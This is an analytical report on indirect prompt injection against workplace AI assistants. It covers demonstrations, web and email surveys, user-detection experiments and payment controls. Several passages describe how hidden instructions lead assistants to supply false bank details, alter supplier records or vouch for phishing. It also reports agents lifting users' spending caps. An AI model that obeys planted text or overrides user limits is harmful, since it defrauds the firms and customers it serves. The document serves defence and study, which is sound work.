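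Attackers can also use an assistant's drafts to pass false claims within the firm. A form for changing a supplier's bank details may have a field for whether someone has confirmed the change by phone, and an attacker could induce the assistant to fill in "yes". The clerk submitting the form can catch this, because they know whether they made the call. But if they assume a colleague made it, they may leave the answer unchanged, and it will then look to the manager like the clerk's own report.

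The false request now has to get past two people, but their judgements aren't independent. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies caught roughly 30% of the faulty ones. If the clerk and manager each caught 30% independently, 49% of false requests (0.7 × 0.7) would get through. If the clerk's name reassured the manager, who then caught only 10% of the false requests the clerk had passed, 63% would get through (0.7 × 0.9). These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for supplier payments.

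A reply can also pass the attacker's instructions on to other people. Email programs usually copy the earlier message, including any hidden text, below the reply. The next recipient's assistant may then read the instructions in an email from a trusted colleague. The instructions could even reach another company, whose filters might have blocked an email from the attacker's own address.

The closest published demonstration involved an insider. Zenity altered an automated routine that an administrator had connected to the assistant Einstein. When an employee ran the routine through the assistant, the routine also sent phishing emails to customers from that employee's inbox. This is good evidence that an assistant can be used to send phishing emails in an employee's name, but it doesn't show that an outsider could cause this by planting text.

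### Three levels of access to the supplier's bank details

The worst an outsider could do to the firm in the supplier example depends on what the firm's assistant can do. The comparison below assumes that the assistant always follows the attacker's instructions, although the better current models rarely follow them.

| The assistant can | The most an outsider could achieve | Who could still stop the payment |
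|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A false account number in an answer, and possibly a leak of everything the assistant can read | The clerk, and anyone who approves the payment |
| Summarise and draft | A complete change request with a false account number and a false report of a check, and false payment instructions to customers | The clerk and the manager for a change request; the clerk and the customer for a letter |
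| Summarise, draft and edit supplier records | False account numbers and contact details for every supplier the clerk can edit | Possibly nobody at the firm |

An assistant that only summarises can still lead someone to pay an attacker. In a demonstration reported by SecurityWeek, Zenity got Google's Gemini to give a user the attacker's bank account when the user asked for a particular customer's. Google said it had since deployed defences that fix this type of problem. Such an assistant could also hide a genuine supplier's email warning the firm about a fraud. But somebody has to act on each wrong answer, so the attacker gains one payment at a time, whereas a leak like EchoLeak doesn't depend on anyone acting on an answer.

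If the assistant can draft documents, the attacker gets one that is ready to submit. If the clerk and manager let it through, the firm will send every later payment for that supplier to the wrong account until someone notices. The attacker can also reach the firm's customers, whose payments the firm's own approval process doesn't cover. If the assistant can send its drafts without asking, the clerk can't stop them first.

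If the assistant can edit supplier records, an attacker can divert payments to many suppliers at once. Suppose the firm pays 200 suppliers £5,000 each on the last day of the month. One false answer about a supplier's bank details could divert £5,000, while one email that led the assistant to edit all the records could divert £1 million in a single payment run. A real attacker would probably change fewer records, because 200 suppliers with the same bank account would look odd to the bank, even if the firm didn't notice. Changing ten records could still divert £50,000.

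This worst case can happen only if the clerk could have changed the records alone. If the supplier database requires a second person to approve every change of bank account, an assistant using the clerk's rights needs that approval too. The manager can then refuse the request, as with a draft.

Firms may guard phone numbers less carefully than bank accounts, and the Einstein demonstration changed contact details rather than payment details. An attacker could do the same here by getting the assistant to replace the supplier's phone number, then sending an ordinary email about a new bank account. A careful clerk who called the number on file to confirm the change would reach the attacker. The call would no longer be an independent check, because the assistant could change the number.

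## How often do these attacks happen outside demonstrations?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far on their own test accounts. Those tests show what can go wrong, but a firm deciding how much to spend on protection also needs to know how often criminals use these methods and what they gain.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

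1. A researcher demonstrates an attack, which shows that it is possible on a particular product.
2. Someone finds an attack text in circulation, on a public web page or in real email. This shows that somebody wrote it, but not that any assistant obeyed it.
3. Someone confirms that a real user's assistant followed such a text.
4. Someone traces a loss to the attack and puts a figure on it.

EchoLeak, the false warning in Gmail and Gray Swan's contest all belong to the first grade. So do two newer cases that involve money. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 and puts an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asks the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and can deliver a convincing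 phishing message inside the bank's own app. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that when researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, nine bypassed users' policies and lifted the spending caps.

The 17 preprints with hidden requests for good reviews belong to the second grade, as do the 50 requests that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. So does almost everything else known about attacks outside the laboratory.

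### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for attack texts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month, mostly static pages from the English-speaking web. A program first picked out phrases typical of known attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its intent and by whether it looked out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. The last two steps mattered because most of the first hits were harmless passages in research papers, teaching material and security articles that quoted attacks to explain them.

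Many of the remaining texts weren't criminal either. Some were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some website owners asked assistants to add useful context to summaries, while others asked them to recommend the owner's business over its rivals. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google classed two groups of texts as malicious. A small number tried to steal data, and others tried to make the assistant delete all the files on its user's computer. Google published one of the deletion texts and judged it unlikely to work. It found few of the more advanced methods that security researchers had described in 2025, and concluded that most of the writers were individuals experimenting or joking.

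Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. If the number kept rising at that rate, it would triple in a year. But Google gives no counts, and if they were small, such as 25 cases rising to 33, the increase could easily be chance. Snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for that. The figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest in these attacks, but it doesn't measure how many succeed.

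In an academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most came from a few templates copied from site to site. An employee's assistant that opened 50 random pages on each of 240 working days a year would encounter a planted instruction about once in eight and a half years. A firm with 1,000 such employees would encounter nearly 120 a year, though many of those would be pranks or attempts to keep software away.

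Employees don't open pages at random, and an attacker can try to draw them to a particular one. On the other hand, about 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata, so they wouldn't reach an assistant that receives only the displayed text.

### What a search of public pages misses

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, so it lacks most of social media. It also doesn't contain email, shared folders, support tickets or job applications, where the office assistant in the supplier example would encounter text written by outsiders.

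This probably biases the results towards pranks, since a prankster who wants every visiting chatbot to talk like a bird has good reason to publish the attack on a website. A criminal who wants to change one supplier's bank details can email the firm directly and has little reason to publish the attack, because anyone could discover it before the right reader visited the page.

Searching for known phrases can also miss attacks with uncommon wording, as Google acknowledges about its own method. Even if they had been on public pages, a search like Google's would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI, and the emails that falsely claimed authorisation, which contained no command.

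### What two security vendors saw and what they concluded

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more purposeful attempt found in Unit 42's own monitoring data. A web page advertised "military glasses" with a sham discount and invented customer comments. Advertising platforms may use AI to screen such pages, and this one contained 24 attempts to get a reviewing system to approve it. The scammer had hidden the text in many ways, apparently so that at least one version would get through, and had labelled some of the methods in the page's code. Part of the text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. The scammer was counting on the system to assume that an earlier check had been done, the same assumption that lets a false account number pass from clerk to manager.

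The page is good evidence that someone wanted to deceive an AI reviewer, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a reviewing system in actual use.

Unit 42 describes 12 cases in detail. Four aimed at payments: a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. Another promoted a site posing as a well-known betting platform. Across Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make the assistant produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages. They almost exactly fit six, three and two cases out of 21, but would also fit much larger totals.

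The severity ratings also need care, because Unit 42 rates each text by what its author seems to want. It rates one page "critical" for an order to delete a database, hidden from human readers, although the order could do nothing unless an agent with access to a database read the page and obeyed. Unit 42 infers from texts like this one that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique.

Forcepoint, another security vendor, published its findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten texts the company found on live websites. Two targeted agents that can make payments. One gave step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other was written to steer agents to a donation page on the payment service Stripe.

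The PayPal text comes from a website that Unit 42 had already listed, so the two firms found the same attempt. Sewani takes the exact amount and detailed steps as a sign that the author intended immediate use. That may be right, but a joke or an experiment could include the same details. The payment account in Unit 42's list has the same name as a second website carrying the text, a connection that a thief would probably have tried to hide.

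Several of Forcepoint's other examples look even less like organised crime. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is a request for repeated mentions of cows. A third, which Forcepoint classes as theft of a secret key, also includes an instruction to the assistant not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so it may well be part of a puzzle.

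Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but he shows no completed payment, deletion or theft. He also suspects that organised tools are involved, because several sites use the same template. The repeated templates that Khodayari and Acharya found are consistent with that, but people also copy jokes and marketing tricks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

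Both vendors sell products that block such pages, and each report ends by telling customers that they are protected. The vendors' views about the intent behind the texts and the size of the danger therefore warrant more caution than the existence of the texts, which other researchers can check by inspecting the named sites.

### Planted instructions in phishing email

The closest match to the supplier example is a phishing campaign that the security vendor Barracuda described in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The campaign targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence, with a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen login details. Hidden text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent, in case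 the recipient would otherwise have ignored it. The email came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get through the filters.

Barracuda's other real-world examples include an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the AI assistant that summarised it. The attacker wanted the assistant to add a false priority task to change a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would send the attacker money.

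This is stronger evidence of criminal intent than most of the web pages provide, because a phishing email is aimed at a victim and the invoice text offers an obvious way to make money. It still belongs to the second grade. Infosecurity Magazine reports no successful attack or loss, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

### Why the FBI's fraud figures don't answer the question

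In business email compromise, criminals impersonate or take over a business email account, usually to divert a payment. It is one of the costliest crimes in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints victims filed online. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes that this edition was the first to count AI-related complaints separately, so there are no earlier counts to compare them with.

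| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| AI-related, all types of crime | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Business email compromise that refers to AI | 135 | $30.3 million |

The last row covers complaints that the FBI classes as AI-related because they contain any reference to artificial intelligence. Investment scams account for 71% of the losses in these complaints. In the FBI's examples, criminals use AI themselves, such as a chatbot to write an email in a chief executive's style or a cloned voice to request a transfer. None of the examples involves a victim misled by their own assistant, so the row is not a reliable estimate of fraud that passed through one.

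If the clerk's firm lost money after an assistant summarised a fraudulent email, the finance director would probably report that a criminal had posed as a supplier. The FBI would record a business email compromise, and would count it as AI-related only if the complaint mentioned AI. If the director did mention the assistant, the case would be one of the 135, along with cases involving cloned voices and machine-written emails.

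The 135 complaints don't set a lower or upper limit on fraud through assistants, since there may be no such cases among them and many among the other 24,633. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Asking victims whether an assistant had summarised the message or drafted the payment request would at least separate the two uses of AI, although they could report only what they knew.

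### No confirmed losses, and two explanations

Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Barracuda describe no case in which planted text demonstrably led a real user's assistant to cause a loss, and the FBI's figures can't be used to identify one. Others may have recorded such a case, since these organisations did not investigate, for example, thefts from agents that hold cryptocurrency or break-ins through programmers' AI tools. For ordinary office assistants, their reports contain no cases in the third or fourth grade.

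One explanation is that victims don't recognise these attacks. The loss looks like ordinary supplier fraud, and the firm may not have kept the records that would show otherwise. Even if the firm has the assistant's summary, it may mistake a planted account number for the assistant's own error. If an attacker used the assistant to get a better ranking, the honest supplier who lost the contract would have no reason to suspect anything.

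A firm that does work out what happened may keep it private, because going public would mean telling customers that an outsider had manipulated its software. The clerk would also have to admit approving something without checking it. The firm might report the problem only to the assistant's developer, who could fix it without naming the victim.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that attacks through assistants are much rarer than ordinary email fraud, but it is compatible with hundreds of them. If, hypothetically, one successful attack in 100 became public, there would still be about a 5% chance of hearing of none after 300 attacks (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If only one in 1,000 became public, the same would be true of 3,000 attacks. By comparison, the FBI received nearly 25,000 complaints of business email compromise in one year.

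The other explanation is that few criminals have tried these attacks. Victims of business email compromise reported an average loss of about $123,000 per complaint, and a criminal can commit that fraud by deceiving a person directly. Hiding instructions for an assistant adds work and another step that may fail. Google similarly argues that attackers were discouraged because they regarded these methods as difficult and because AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions even when an attack got through. It expects both obstacles to shrink as agents become more capable and criminals automate their work. But the newest models resist these attacks better, so the 32% rise is a poor basis for predicting how many attacks will succeed.

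## Do people notice when an assistant's answer has been manipulated?

Some losses may go unreported because victims never realise that anyone has interfered with their assistant. Researchers can test this by manipulating an assistant's answers and asking users whether anything seemed wrong. In three experiments from 2026, most people failed to spot the manipulation, even when they had been warned. Other results suggest that a good warning can still change what people do.

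### Nine work tasks with a compromised agent

The experiment closest to office work, reported in February 2026, took place on HAT-Lab, a research platform that imitates jobs people do with an AI agent. The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing fares. The participants knew AI well (87% used language models frequently or every day), and 89% had a university degree.

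Every task contained an attack. In the hiring task, invisible text in a CV led the agent to inflate the applicant's qualifications. In the travel task, a planted instruction made the agent add $10 to one company's fare, so that its rival looked cheaper. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

Each participant saw one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert they had to acknowledge, which interrupted their work when the agent produced suspicious output.

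| Warning | Noticed something odd, or was unsure |
|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

Fewer people understood what had happened. With the one-time notice, 2.7% correctly identified the attack. With the interrupting alert, the figure appears to be 17.2%, although the paper doesn't use a consistent name for this measure.

Because every task contained an attack, the results don't show how many people would have answered "unsure" about an honest agent. The alert also warned that the output was suspicious, so some people who then reported something odd may only have been repeating the alert.

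The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. In one task, the agent wrote cover letters in which "University" had become "Universität". Only 6.3% of people who saw the one-time notice noticed anything odd, compared with 40% of those who saw the alert. For a web search with made-up citations, the figure rose from 9.8% to 50%. But it rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the false fare, and from 9.3% to 15% for an agent that leaked private information by email.

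An alert makes people look again, which is usually enough to spot a German word in an English letter. A false fare looks like any other fare, so the only way to catch it is to look up the real price. The researchers conclude that a warning should interrupt people and that the check it calls for should be easy. A supplier's false account number is more like the false fare than the German word, so an alert alone would probably not help the accounts clerk much.

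People who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted the agent more. Some took the warnings as evidence that someone was monitoring the system properly.

### What the HAT-Lab percentages count

The group sizes in the HAT-Lab paper don't match. According to its description of the method, the researchers randomly divided participants into groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the results table lists 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, and the main text doesn't explain the difference.

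The percentages appear to be shares of tasks rather than of people. The reported 20.0% can't have come from a group of 103 people, because 20 people would be 19.4% and 21 would be 20.4%, but it is exactly 12 out of 60. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6% either, since 15 would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%. But those 183 people completed three tasks each, and 47 of the 549 tasks is 8.6%. All nine percentages in the table, including the separate figures for IT professionals and everyone else, fit whole numbers of tasks in this way.

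So the analysis probably did use groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, although the paper presents it as a share of participants. If so, people noticed something in 128 of 909 tasks. The paper also reports that 85 people (28%) noticed an attack, which makes sense if this includes everyone who noticed an attack in at least one of their three tasks.

The uneven groups are a bigger worry than the mislabelled percentages. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one of them. The researchers may have planned unequal groups and described them wrongly, or they may have moved people afterwards. If they moved people based on their behaviour, such as whether they had seen the warning, the comparison between warnings would be unfair. If the table is taken at face value, the difference between the one-time notice and the alert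 is too large to be chance, but the difference between the reminder and the alert, 36 against 45 of 180 tasks, could easily be chance.

A widespread attack can be discovered even if each person is unlikely to notice it. If each employee who encountered an attack had an independent 8.6% chance of finding something odd, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one of 20 employees did. At the 2.7% rate for identifying the attack, the chance would be about 42%. Someone would therefore probably discover an attacker who sent the same text to hundreds of firms, but an attacker who targeted a single clerk might go undiscovered. This makes it a little less likely that large campaigns have gone entirely unnoticed, but it is weak evidence about targeted fraud.

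### Do experts notice less?

The HAT-Lab researchers report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with technical expertise notice fewer attacks than others. With the one-time notice, the detection rate was 6.8% for 69 IT professionals and 9.6% for 114 other participants. These rates are equal to 14 of 207 tasks and 33 of 342 tasks, and as shares of people they would be about five and 11 participants. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four, even if each person's three tasks counted as independent observations.

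The professionals also did slightly worse with the other two warnings, but even with all three groups combined, such a difference would arise by chance roughly one time in six. The two kinds of participant also did different mixes of tasks, because the researchers gave the software and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. If the attacks in those tasks were harder to notice, that would have made the professionals do worse.

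The paper also compares the two groups on the software tasks alone. None of the professionals noticed when the agent recommended a malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. When the agent misjudged a job applicant's code, 9.1% of the professionals noticed, compared with 13.5% of the others. But the others' percentages would be consistent with just three and five people out of 37. The results are a reason not to assume that technical staff will catch these attacks, but they don't show that expertise makes people worse at catching them.

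The experiment also defined "experts" as people with advanced IT or coding skills, which don't give them special knowledge of taxi fares or of a particular patient. The comparison therefore doesn't show how an accounts clerk who has dealt with a supplier for ten years would react to a false statement about that supplier.

The researchers also conclude that people recognise risky tasks but don't act more safely. Participants rated an attack on a medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, in the published questionnaire for the cover-letter task, participants learn about the manipulation before they rate how serious it is. If the other questionnaires used the same order, the ratings show what participants thought once they knew about the attack, and they may not have had that concern while working.

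### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An assistant often gives reasons for its answer, and an attacker may be able to influence those too. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether a good explanation can keep people trusting a wrong answer. They showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI system's answer and a short explanation for each question. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. The participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

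The researchers measure the effect with a trust gap:

trust gap = mean trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations − mean trust in correct answers

The gap is people's trust in wrong answers minus their trust in correct ones. It would be large and negative if people could tell the two apart perfectly. A gap of zero means they trusted both equally, and a positive gap means they trusted the wrong answers more.

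| Main reason for the rating | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |

People cited the explanation as the reason for their trust rating about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those ratings, trust was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 lower for wrong answers, so the paper's claim that people trusted both "nearly" equally holds only for ratings based on the explanation.

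People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished right from wrong answers much better than people who relied on the explanation, because they trusted correct answers more. The two groups gave wrong answers almost the same average rating, 4.47 and 4.53 respectively. The first group's average, slightly above the middle of the scale, could mean that most of them gave wrong answers middling ratings, or that some confidently rejected those answers while others confidently accepted them.

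Wrong answers scored 0.06 lower than correct ones, a difference that is not statistically significant but may not be zero. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 lower to 0.04 higher. That would rule out a large difference, but the calculation treats thousands of ratings as independent even though each person gave 40 of them, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The participants also chose their own reasons. Someone who knew the answer would naturally say they had relied on knowledge, so the results can't show that telling people to use their own knowledge would make them more accurate. The study is unclear about the explanations for correct answers. According to its definition of the gap, they had no persuasive framing, but according to its description of the experiment, they used the same template as those for wrong answers. If the explanations for correct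 answers were plainer, the wrong answers had an unfair advantage.

Trust ratings also don't measure what people do. Someone who rates their trust in an answer at 4.5 out of 7 might still check it before paying an invoice, and these participants had no payments to make. Fan and colleagues recruited them from a US university and an online work platform, and acknowledge that professionals with something at stake might behave differently.

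### When a wrong answer seems better than a correct one

In some subjects, people trusted the wrong answers more than the correct ones:

| Subject | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
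| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions, people rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in correct ones at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers about 0.2 points more. One likely reason is that readers can sometimes find a mistake in a mathematical argument by following it, but to spot a false medical statistic they have to know the right figure or look it up. A supplier's account number is an extreme case, because reasoning about the number can't show who owns the account.

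The most persuasive explanations sounded like an expert's and tended to cite research or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. The best combination scored 0.91 of a point above the correct answers, but that figure is probably too high. The researchers tried 126 combinations with only about 49 ratings each, so some would score high by chance. The general preference for citations is more believable because it rests on many more ratings.

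Staff who have learned to distrust gushing or pushy text may still miss a manipulated answer, because an attacker can have the assistant write "Account details matched against the supplier's March invoice" in the same tone it uses for everything else.

The two experiments produced conflicting results on who is most vulnerable. In Fan and colleagues' study, participants with at least a bachelor's degree marked wrong answers down by 0.5 to 0.6 points, compared with 0.19 for those without one. People over 65 marked them down by 1.07 points, compared with 0.14 for those aged 18 to 24. In HAT-Lab, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer attacks than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%), and people under 35 noticed more than older people (9.4% against 5.5%).

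Another oddity is that the HAT-Lab comparisons imply people noticed something in only 75 tasks, whereas the results for the three warnings imply 128. The paper may have used a stricter definition of noticing, but its main text doesn't mention one. The studies also measured different things, since a person can distrust an answer without noticing that anyone has tampered with it. An employer would have little basis for choosing reviewers by age or education.

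### Shoppers who see the "Sponsored" label and buy anyway

Language models playing shoppers were easy to steer towards a seller's product, and real shoppers are fairly easy to steer too. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to promote. Some participants used an ordinary search page with these books near the top, while others talked to one of five leading AI models.

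| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Most failures came from not noticing bias. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the AI persuaded openly, and 14.6% did when it hid its aim. Participants who reported bias in the openly persuasive models were about 80% accurate when naming the promoted books.

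The labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the fall in sales from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but also much less effective. An attacker who wants to change someone's preference may face the same tradeoff, but one who only wants to replace an account number doesn't need to persuade anyone.

Choosing a promoted book may also have been reasonable, since the researchers had picked the books at random and promotion was no sign of poor quality. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points. A clerk who learned that an outsider had supplied an account number would have a much stronger reason to change their mind.

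### Warnings that work without better detection

The shopping experiment suggests that people can notice a manipulation and still go along with it. The reverse also seems to happen. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to manipulate them ten times, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its neighbour. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

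Some participants worked without help. Others read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and some of these also had to write an example of such a tactic. The remaining participants had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked when a separate program detected manipulation. Some could dismiss its warning, while the rest had to write a reply before continuing.

People without help followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time. Those who saw warnings they could dismiss did so 53.7% of the time, the only clear improvement over no help. Yet they didn't flag significantly more messages or report greater awareness. Across the experiment, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. A well-timed warning may make people hesitate and choose differently without giving them a clear idea of what is wrong.

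The number of missed messages is somewhat misleading because some messages that were supposed to contain manipulation did not. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 51 planned manipulations without knowing which messages were supposed to contain one, and they both found manipulation in only 40. The experiment also had only about 30 people in each group, too few to show which kind of warning is best. People who had to write a reply followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not clearly different from the rate among people who got no help or the simpler warning.

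That result complicates HAT-Lab's advice to interrupt people. Both experiments support showing a warning when something suspicious happens, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from making people do extra work in response. An employee who has to write a sentence after every warning may start writing anything to dismiss it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that warnings can work. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some saw on-screen warnings that identified each manipulative tactic, highlighted the words that used it, and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than they would have without the warnings.

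By contrast, the general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes hadn't changed how far medical students followed its advice. The difference is probably that these warnings were specific. In interviews before the main experiment, one person said they had felt the chatbot pushing them "but I didn't know how" until they saw the labels. The same interviews suggest that more information isn't always better, since people rarely used a panel that listed every tactic and many found it overwhelming.

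All 488 participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would also have put people off good advice. The experiment measured changes of opinion, and its warnings identified tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. A warning system that looks for such language could help with a seller's pitch, but it would probably miss a false statement that uses none of these tactics, such as "The supplier's new account number is below". Fan and colleagues' results also suggest that an attacker has little to gain from flattery anyway.

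### General caution and knowledge of the case

In these experiments, people who judged answers by their explanations barely favored correct answers over wrong ones. On this evidence, reviewers have little reason to treat a clear, well-argued answer as more likely to be true.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much either. In HAT-Lab, people who said they often or always double-checked AI output noticed 8.26% of attacks, while those who said they checked less often noticed 8.22%. People who were confident they could spot problems did no better than those who weren't. These are self-reports, and many people probably overestimate how much they check, but employers have to rely on similar assurances when staff say they are careful with AI.

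Among participants who distrusted a particular answer, 23% reported something odd, compared with 7% of other participants. The researchers treat this distrust as a cause of better detection, but it could just as well be a result, since anyone who finds an error in an answer will trust it less.

Knowing the case gives a reviewer something to compare the answer with. A clerk who spoke to the supplier yesterday and heard nothing about a new bank has reason to question the summary, however well written it is. A manager waiting for a contract deadline would wonder why a list of urgent emails didn't mention it, but a careful colleague who didn't know about the contract would see nothing wrong with the list. Fan and colleagues' results fit this but also show its limits, because people who relied on their own knowledge still trusted wrong answers moderately. The reviewer has to know the specific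 fact the attacker changed, so ten years of dealing with a supplier won't help a clerk who has never memorised its account number.

An approval request may also misdescribe the action the reviewer is asked to approve. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), human confirmation is more useful for plainly dangerous actions, such as switching on a camera, than for actions that an attacker can present as part of the task.

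## Which business checks catch a manipulated summary or draft?

Because most people miss a manipulated answer, a firm needs procedures that work even when the summary looks normal. A check adds protection only if it uses information that neither the attacker nor the assistant could influence.

Which source the clerk should check a summary against depends on the attack. If hidden text in another email corrupts the summary of a supplier's genuine email, the clerk can find the error by opening the genuine email, because the attacker didn't write it. If the attacker wrote the email that appears to come from the supplier, the summary will match it, so the clerk has to ask the supplier.

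### A second reader or a phone call

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, and five are fraudulent. A clerk who reads only the assistant's summary catches 25% of the frauds. These figures are assumptions. The firm could have a manager read the same summary, or have someone call each supplier on the number already on file.

| Procedure | Frauds that pass in an average year |
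|---|---|
| The clerk reads the summary | 3.75 |
| The manager reads it too, and errs independently of the clerk | 2.81 |
| The manager reads it too, and misses the same cases | 3.75 |
| Someone calls the number on file, and the call misses 5% of frauds | 0.25 |

How much the manager adds depends on how often the two people make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of the frauds, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the number that get past both is:

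5 × [*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)]

With *m* at 0.75, this gives 2.81, 3.28 and 3.75 when ρ is 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. The true correlation is probably high, because both people are looking for clues in the same few sentences, and neither can find one if the summary contains none.

At ten minutes each, the calls take about 167 hours a year, or £5,000 at £30 an hour. They stop 3.5 more frauds than the clerk's reading does, which works out to about 48 hours per extra fraud stopped. A manager who spent five minutes on each summary would use 83 hours to stop 0.94 frauds at best, or 89 hours per fraud. Even if the calls missed half the frauds, they would do better than two independent readers. If each fraud costs £50,000, the calls pay for themselves as long as a fraudulent request arrives more than about once every seven years.

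*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. A second radiologist who saw the same suggestion would therefore be a weak safeguard, although the results don't show whether the radiologists misjudged the same images.

Extra readers are more useful when the error is visible in the text and the readers differ. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The test didn't count false alarms, which would also add up with more reviewers. A firm could catch more miscopied digits by using a second, different model, but no number of models can establish who owns the account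 by reading the supplier's email.

An AI checker can also create false confidence. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from ten documents and asked a model to check the data. It approved nine of the ten wrong publication dates and missed every entry swapped between columns or rows. It also cited page numbers for the swapped entries, which a manager might well take as proof that someone had checked them.

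### Established payment controls

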